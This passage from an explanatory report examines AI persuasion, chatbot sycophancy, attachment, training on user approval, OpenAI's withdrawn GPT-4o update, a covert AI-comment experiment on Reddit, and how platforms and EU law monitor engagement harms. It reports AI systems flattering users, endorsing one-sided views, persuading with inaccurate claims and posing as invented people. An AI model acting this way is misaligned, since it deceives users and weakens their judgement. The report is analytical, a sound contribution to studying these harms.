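A chatbot can tailor its arguments to a person by answering the objection they have just raised. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with either an AI or a person who tried to change their mind. The researchers did not tell them which it was. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

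| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public (132) | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters (56) | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Many later had two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive.

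The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims may itself persuade people, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, so they don't show how much tailoring matters.

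Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were wrong. Giving people reasons to weigh is normally compatible with their autonomy, but most people cannot check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

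Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The researchers detected no remaining effect from human persuaders and no effect on a new donation. However, a chatbot in a messaging app could return to a subject every week, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

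The same ability can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. So whether a chatbot corrects false beliefs or spreads them depends largely on what its operators instruct it to argue.

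### Agreement

A chatbot can also influence someone by confirming what she already thinks. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Developers have since released many newer models, so the rate may be different now.

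To measure the effect on users, the researchers asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done. Afterwards, those it had endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In related experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and wrote a message to the other person. About 50% apologised or admitted fault after reading a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after reading a critical one.

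The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the differences combine the effects of endorsement and criticism. People who talked to no one might have been nearly as sure of themselves as those who received endorsement. The live experiment also measured what people said they were willing to do, but did not track whether they later made peace.

In an experiment with 801 people, researchers attributed the same replies to either an AI or a person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its replies changed their judgement just as much.

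Chatbots may also weaken users' judgement outside experiments, though severe cases seem rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it could do this. In some, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting him. In others, it passed definite moral judgement on someone after hearing only one side, or wrote whole personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

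Severe potential for such harm appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but was more common when people talked about relationships or lifestyle. At a rate just below that limit, a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day would still have nearly 100,000 severe cases daily. The analysis covers the content of conversations, and a worrying conversation doesn't always change what someone believes or does. The potential for harm also became more common over time. Changes in the model could explain the increase, but people may also have begun to bring it more personal problems.

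### Attachment

Some people become attached to a chatbot and turn to it instead of to other people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, examined this in 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. It measured their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

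The researchers randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence.

More worryingly, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot. Heavy use may make people lonely, but lonely people may also have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

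Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while. In experiments that Julian De Freitas and colleagues published in 2025, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The longest experiment lasted a week, so these results don't rule out a loss of human contact over time. Someone could feel better after every conversation and still see less of her friends after a year. A person with nobody to call, though, may have little human contact for a chatbot to replace.

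### What training on approval rewards

Developers often train chatbots partly on users' reactions. The model writes several replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the highest-rated ones more likely. If a thumbs-up raises the score, the model learns to write what people approve of.

Suppose a user asks whether she was right to shout at her sister. In this invented example, the developer combines a score for the quality of the reply with the share of users who would approve of it:

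| | Quality | Approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training favours flattery once approval gets more than 25% of the weight, even when the developer still gives most of the weight to quality. As with Facebook's ranking, a modest change in the weights can reverse the order.

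Research suggests that user approval pushes chatbots towards sycophancy and towards conversations that could weaken users' judgement. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies about 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their judgement.

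The same process could strengthen attachment. If a developer tests two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that people return to more often, it may select the version that makes them more dependent, even if nobody intended that. The evidence for this is less direct, because none of these studies trained a chatbot on approval and then measured whether its users became more attached.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

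In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional training signal. It believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

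Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model at length said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

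OpenAI trusted the encouraging numbers over a vague sense of unease, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial with users was a particularly weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new training signal had rewarded. If people like flattery, they will reward it in both training and the trial.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This was quick but only reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

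OpenAI reversed this failure quickly compared with many of those described earlier. It had kept a working earlier version, and its staff had the authority to restore it. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old model couldn't help anyone who had already quit a job or broken off a friendship on the withdrawn version's advice. OpenAI's accounts don't estimate how many people that version harmed.

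OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, which would give testers' impressions more influence. It also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, which may help if people come to regret flattering advice. However, a chatbot could also raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies its users, as the long-term recommender did in the simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues.

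### From a separate chat to a social platform

The results so far come from stand-alone chatbots or chats that researchers built for experiments. They probably apply best to private assistants and companions in messaging apps, where people also have long one-on-one conversations. Even there, the effects may be larger or smaller. Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid to take part, while someone on WhatsApp can leave after one message. But users can easily consult an assistant many times a day if it sits beside their chats with friends.

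The results apply less well to public threads, where replies are usually short and other users can contradict them. The persuasion experiment that limited the AI to messages of about 50 words is a closer match, and there the AI was only as persuasive as a skilled person. But one public reply can reach thousands of readers, including many who never asked the chatbot anything.

Platforms also combine chatbots with feed ranking. A company could use what someone tells its assistant to choose which posts to show them, or use their activity in the feed to decide what the assistant brings up. Experiments that test a chatbot in a separate window can't measure the combined effect.

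### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on a real platform without asking its users. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025) writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers read the comments before posting them. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers said they used 13 accounts, while Willison writes of dozens.

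The AI made more than 1,000 comments under invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Readers may give an argument more weight if they think the writer has lived through what he describes. When they do, they rely on a false reason that they cannot check. This comes close to manipulation, defined as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide.

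The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment afterwards. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the importance of the subject justified "disobeying the rules". This defence has some merit. An experiment on unsuspecting users would be more realistic, because people who know that they may be talking to an AI could argue differently, and covert influence operations don't ask for consent.

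The moderators complained to the university. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias (2025) also condemned it as unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. The researchers behind Facebook's earlier emotional-contagion experiment could at least point to a data policy that users had accepted, whereas the rules of r/changemyview gave users a reason to believe they were talking to people.

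Researchers can study AI persuasion without deceiving people who never agreed to take part. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). That method can't show how a real discussion would unfold. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to a real discussion by recruiting people who gave informed consent but weren't told whether their partner was an AI. These participants knew they were in a study, which made the conversations somewhat less realistic. The Zurich team avoided that problem by experimenting on the forum's users without their consent, but the university has said that the results will not be published.

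## Noticing and correcting shifts in users' behaviour

The alarms at the hypothetical lender depend on someone finding wrong recommendations. A feed that gradually gets people to scroll longer may never show a post that anyone would call an error. The company's main metric also rises, which staff may take as good news.

The change can also be too slow to notice. Suppose the average user of a platform spends 0.5% more time on it each month. An alert for monthly changes above 3% would never go off, yet after two years use would be up almost 13%. A chart that adds up each month's small excess over a baseline would reveal the rise but not its cause. If the company switched every user to a new ranking algorithm two years ago, it has no users on the old one to compare them with, so the cause could equally be an election or the collapse of a rival app.

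### What a platform's staff can do

Staff can keep a baseline by leaving a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout, on an older ranking for months. On a platform with 50 million users, a 1% holdout contains 500,000 people. If use averages 50 minutes a day with a standard deviation of 50 minutes, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-second difference in average daily use between the holdout and other users.

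A holdout can also help detect a lasting change in users. Suppose people on the new ranking spend 12 minutes a day longer on the platform than the holdout. Staff then give both groups the same ranking for two weeks, and the gap falls to four minutes. Roughly eight of the 12 minutes came from the posts on display, and four from changes in the users, such as in their habits, interests or the accounts they follow. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang described a similar method at Google in 2015. They found that people who saw many poor advertisements learned to ignore advertisements in general, and Google halved the number it showed in mobile searches.

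Holdouts, like the trials that changed only individual users' feeds, miss changes in what authors write. They can also harm the users kept on the older version if the newer one is safer. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, of changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok withheld the changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have protected him.

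Tests need large control groups to detect changes in rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, detecting a one-fifth reduction takes about 3.5 million people in each group. But when a company tests a protective change, it should decide beforehand how long it will withhold the change from the control group and what result would end the test early.

Staff can also set limits on secondary metrics. For example, a new ranking that raises viewing time might not launch if reports of upsetting posts rise by more than 1%. Such limits work only for harms that somebody measures. Small losses within the limits can also add up. If each of 20 launches lowers user satisfaction by 0.5%, just within the limit, the total loss is 9.5%. Comparison with a holdout group of users who stayed on the original ranking would show the whole loss.

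Companies can also set limits that protect growth from safety measures. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compare the companies' risk reports in the EU with internal documents from American lawsuits. They report that TikTok's leadership initially required new screen-time tools to reduce usage by no more than 5%. A tool that reduced it further would not have met this requirement.

Surveys can show whether people are satisfied with their time on a platform or regret it. With 5,000 answers from each group, the invented platform could detect a rise in regret from 30% to about 33%. Kim and colleagues point out that asking about every post would burden users too much. In their six-month trial, Stray and colleagues put one question a week, chosen at random from five, in people's feeds. Surveys miss users who have already quit, and they can miss a preference shift because someone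 whose wants have changed may be satisfied.

Averages hide harm to small groups, so staff need separate alerts for those groups. If night-time use doubles from 20 to 40 minutes among 1% of users, the overall average rises by only 12 seconds. Alerts set by age group and time of day would catch this, though a school holiday could also set them off. These alerts would miss children who had given a false age and any group that nobody had thought to define.

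A staged release gives a new ranking to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, so that staff can withdraw it before most people are affected. This works well for sudden faults, but users take about three months to respond to a platform change, according to research that Stray and colleagues cite, so a two-week stage mostly measures first reactions. After staff restore the old ranking, people still follow the accounts they found through the new one. Similarly, when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

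None of these instruments helps if nobody is allowed to act on their results when doing so would hurt growth. Data analysts and researchers can run holdouts and surveys, but the managers who decide on launches are often judged on engagement. It would be safer to let someone outside the growth team delay a release or order a rollback, and to require any executive who overrules that person to give a written reason.

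The lawsuits suggest that detecting harmful use was not the main obstacle at Meta and TikTok. Chapman and Steinberg report that both companies tracked compulsive and late-night use in detail, and that each had classed millions of American minors as showing "problematic use" or "objectively harmful usage". The companies included little of this data in their EU risk reports. Many of the documents became public through a filing by school districts suing the companies, and the districts had an interest in choosing the most damaging ones.

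### Controls that users have, and how few use them

Platforms also let people adjust their own feeds. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the largest ones must offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of people's data to predict what they will like. Only 0.2% of TikTok users choose it, according to an unnamed EU official in Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”*. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 169 million users in the EU, so 0.2% would be about 340,000 people.

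The other 99.8% don't necessarily prefer profiling. Some won't know about the option, and TikTok's version replaces a personal selection with generally popular videos, a poor substitute. X's alternative is a clearly visible feed of accounts the user follows, and about a quarter of the people Gauthier and colleagues recruited were already using it.

Chapman and Steinberg report that safety tools such as screen-time limits, break reminders and parental controls had very low uptake, in many cases below 2% of minors. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its break reminders if they had to switch them on. Even tools that people use may change little. One of TikTok's time-limit tools reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to documents from a Kentucky lawsuit that NPR reported on in 2024.

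Time limits can work when people want them and can't dismiss them with a tap. In a randomised trial that the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song published in 2022, participants who could set limits on their future use of social media cut it by roughly 20 minutes a day. The economists also estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, though this figure depends on their model's assumptions. The trial itself is good evidence that some people want help stopping.

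Buttons for rejecting content have weak effects too. In a test with more than 20,000 YouTube users, published by the Mozilla Foundation in 2022, the "not interested" button prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, compared with 43% for a button that blocks a whole channel. Martin reports that the European Commission found that refreshing the TikTok feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. Users who keep seeing the same kind of video after tapping the button will reasonably stop using it. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which people struggled to use such controls and didn't understand how their actions affected the feed.

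Defaults are more powerful because they also affect people who never open the settings. In a 2001 study of an American company's pension plan, participation among new staff rose from about half to 86% when the company enrolled them automatically. Switching off autoplay by default would probably have a smaller effect, because a user who wants the next video straight away can switch it back on in seconds, whereas few people feel an urge to leave their pension plan.

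A company can also weaken a user's choice by not saving it. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed that isn't based on profiling, because the apps kept switching them back to the one that is. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest duties cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess every year how their design, including how they rank content, contributes to "systemic risks" such as harm to mental health, minors or elections. Under Article 35, they must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

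Other articles of the Digital Services Act let outsiders check the results. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit, though the platform chooses and pays the auditor. Article 40 lets regulators demand data. It also gives researchers access to public data and, if a regulator approves their project, to internal data. The procedure for requesting internal data opened only in October 2025. Article 38 separately requires platforms to offer a feed without profiling.

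TikTok's 2025 risk report shows that a platform can complete a risk assessment without measuring the risks. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the report deals with "concentrated content", meaning videos that break no rule but may harm someone who sees many of them. TikTok rated a whole category of risks together, from dangerous challenges to extended use, as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

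TikTok's main safeguard is software that spaces out similar videos, but the report doesn't specify how much repetition the software allows. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, the number of removals gives no information about videos that stay up. TikTok could instead have reported how many users saw, for example, ten or more videos about extreme dieting in an hour, before and after it introduced the software.

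The problem is wider than one company. Chapman and Steinberg found no measures of effectiveness in the first two years of risk reports. In *From First to Second Iteration*, the civil society groups Liberties and EPD found no substantive progress in the second round on risks to public debate and elections.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has brought many cases under the DSA but finished few. It issued its first fine, £104 million against X, in December 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. That was more than a year after its preliminary findings against X, Jacobs reports in *Europe is coming after infinite scroll*. Also in December 2025, TikTok ended a separate case on advertising with binding commitments, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*. By early November 2026, the Commission had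 accused TikTok of breaking the rules in five cases but had not fined it, Mediafax reports.

Several cases concern addictive design, which still has no precise definition. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) describes it as combining design features, user data and algorithms to keep people on a service for as long as possible. Infinite scroll removes the natural place to stop, and because users don't know when the next good video will come, they keep scrolling, much as people keep playing slot machines.

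In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed these risks. TikTok disregarded warning signs such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). In the Commission's view, the app's time limits were too easy to dismiss, and its parental controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and changing how the app ranks content. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

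In July, the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram and told Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. A fine could reach 6% of Meta's yearly revenue, or about $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU*.

The case that most directly concerns the feedback between behaviour and ranking followed on 6 November. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos TikTok recommends, which can trap them in a "rabbit hole" of content about sadness or body image. Martin reports that officials deliberately examined only videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. The officials told journalists that, as far as they knew, no regulator had taken such action against an engagement-based ranking before.

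The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers. An official said the investigators didn't need the exact algorithm, which is plausible because a test account can record what the feed shows after each click. But a sequence of videos doesn't by itself prove that anyone's health got worse. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, so outside researchers can't check its results.

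According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the European Commission found that viewing time outweighs users' stated wish to see less of something in TikTok's recommendations. It wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to reach and test the algorithm regularly. A separate proposal from September, the KIDS Act, would ban platforms from relying only on engagement when recommending content to children.

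Outside researchers could help test whether such changes work, but only if they can get data. Giannetti (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were restricting researchers' access to public data. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by using their browser extension.

### Manipulation and companion chatbots

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant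 harm. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where this distorts behaviour and does similar harm.

A chatbot that pretended to be a doctor to sell someone a dangerous diet could meet every condition of the ban. A feed that adds a few minutes a day to people's use over two years is much harder to bring under it. No single decision stands out, the harm to each person may be small, and perhaps nobody chose a manipulative technique on purpose. The ban covers techniques with a distorting effect as well as those with a distorting aim, but a regulator would still have to prove the effect. The DSA's duty to assess and reduce risks suits gradual shifts better because it doesn't depend on proving manipulation. Even so, *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) notes that recital 67, in the DSA's introductory text, warns against practices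 that distort users' ability to make free and informed decisions.

Rules on companion chatbots have focused on attachment and crises. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over if someone mentioned suicide. It would also have forbidden providers to make dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal.

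The United States relies largely on state laws. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Since November 2025, New York has required a similar crisis procedure and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human. The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement.

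Reminders resemble the time-limit tools that have done little on social platforms. They may also miss the heaviest dependence. Someone who talks to an AI companion for ten minutes 30 times a day spends five hours with it without reaching two continuous hours. A better indicator might combine total time, use at night and declining contact with other people, though companies would need to know even more about their users' lives to measure the last.

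### Whether correcting users is paternalistic

Critics can object that neither engineers nor officials should decide how much scrolling is too much. Adults may enjoy silly videos without regret. Someone with depression may take comfort from other people's videos about it, and a rule against repetition would make those videos harder to find. The objection is more serious when a government is involved, because a power to demand fewer videos on one legal subject could later extend to political subjects. The Commission answers that its TikTok case is not about removing content, but a video that the feed rarely recommends may reach almost nobody.

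Defenders of correction reply that ranking is never neutral. Every feed needs some order, and even a chronological one favours people who post often. *TikTok under the DSA* likewise argues that design choices "are not neutral technical features". If a company already influences how long people stay, changing the ranking replaces one influence with another.

A platform has to rank content somehow, but that doesn't entitle it to hide whatever it dislikes. Whether a ranking is justified depends on whose aims it serves. If a user says she wants fewer dieting videos but the feed keeps showing them because she watches them to the end, following her request gives her more control over her feed and isn't paternalistic in the usual sense. It would be paternalistic for the platform or the state to change her feed if she had thought about her habits and wanted to keep them. Such paternalism is easier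 to justify for a 13-year-old than for an adult.

Remedies differ in how much they leave to her:

| Remedy | What the user can still choose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a feed without profiling | Either feed | Hardly anyone switches |
| Put stated wishes above viewing time | Any content she asks for | She has to say what she wants, and may state ideals she doesn't hold |
| Switch autoplay off by default | Autoplay, after changing a setting | The app can keep prompting her to switch it back on |
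| Require a pause that takes effort to dismiss | To carry on after a delay | It annoys people who are content with their use |
| Limit repetition of sensitive subjects | To search for more | Someone else decides which subjects count |
| Ban infinite scroll | Only services without it | It also affects people it never harmed |

For adults, it makes sense to begin near the top of the table and move down only if a remedy fails. Telling whether a remedy has failed requires a measure other than uptake or time saved. The invented platform could assign each remedy to a random group for at least three months and ask people, the morning after they use it, whether they spent their time as they meant to. If switching off autoplay reduced the share who said no from 30% to 20%, it would have helped, even if total viewing time hardly changed. If viewing time fell but the share who said no stayed the same,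 the company would have changed people's behaviour without giving them more control over it.
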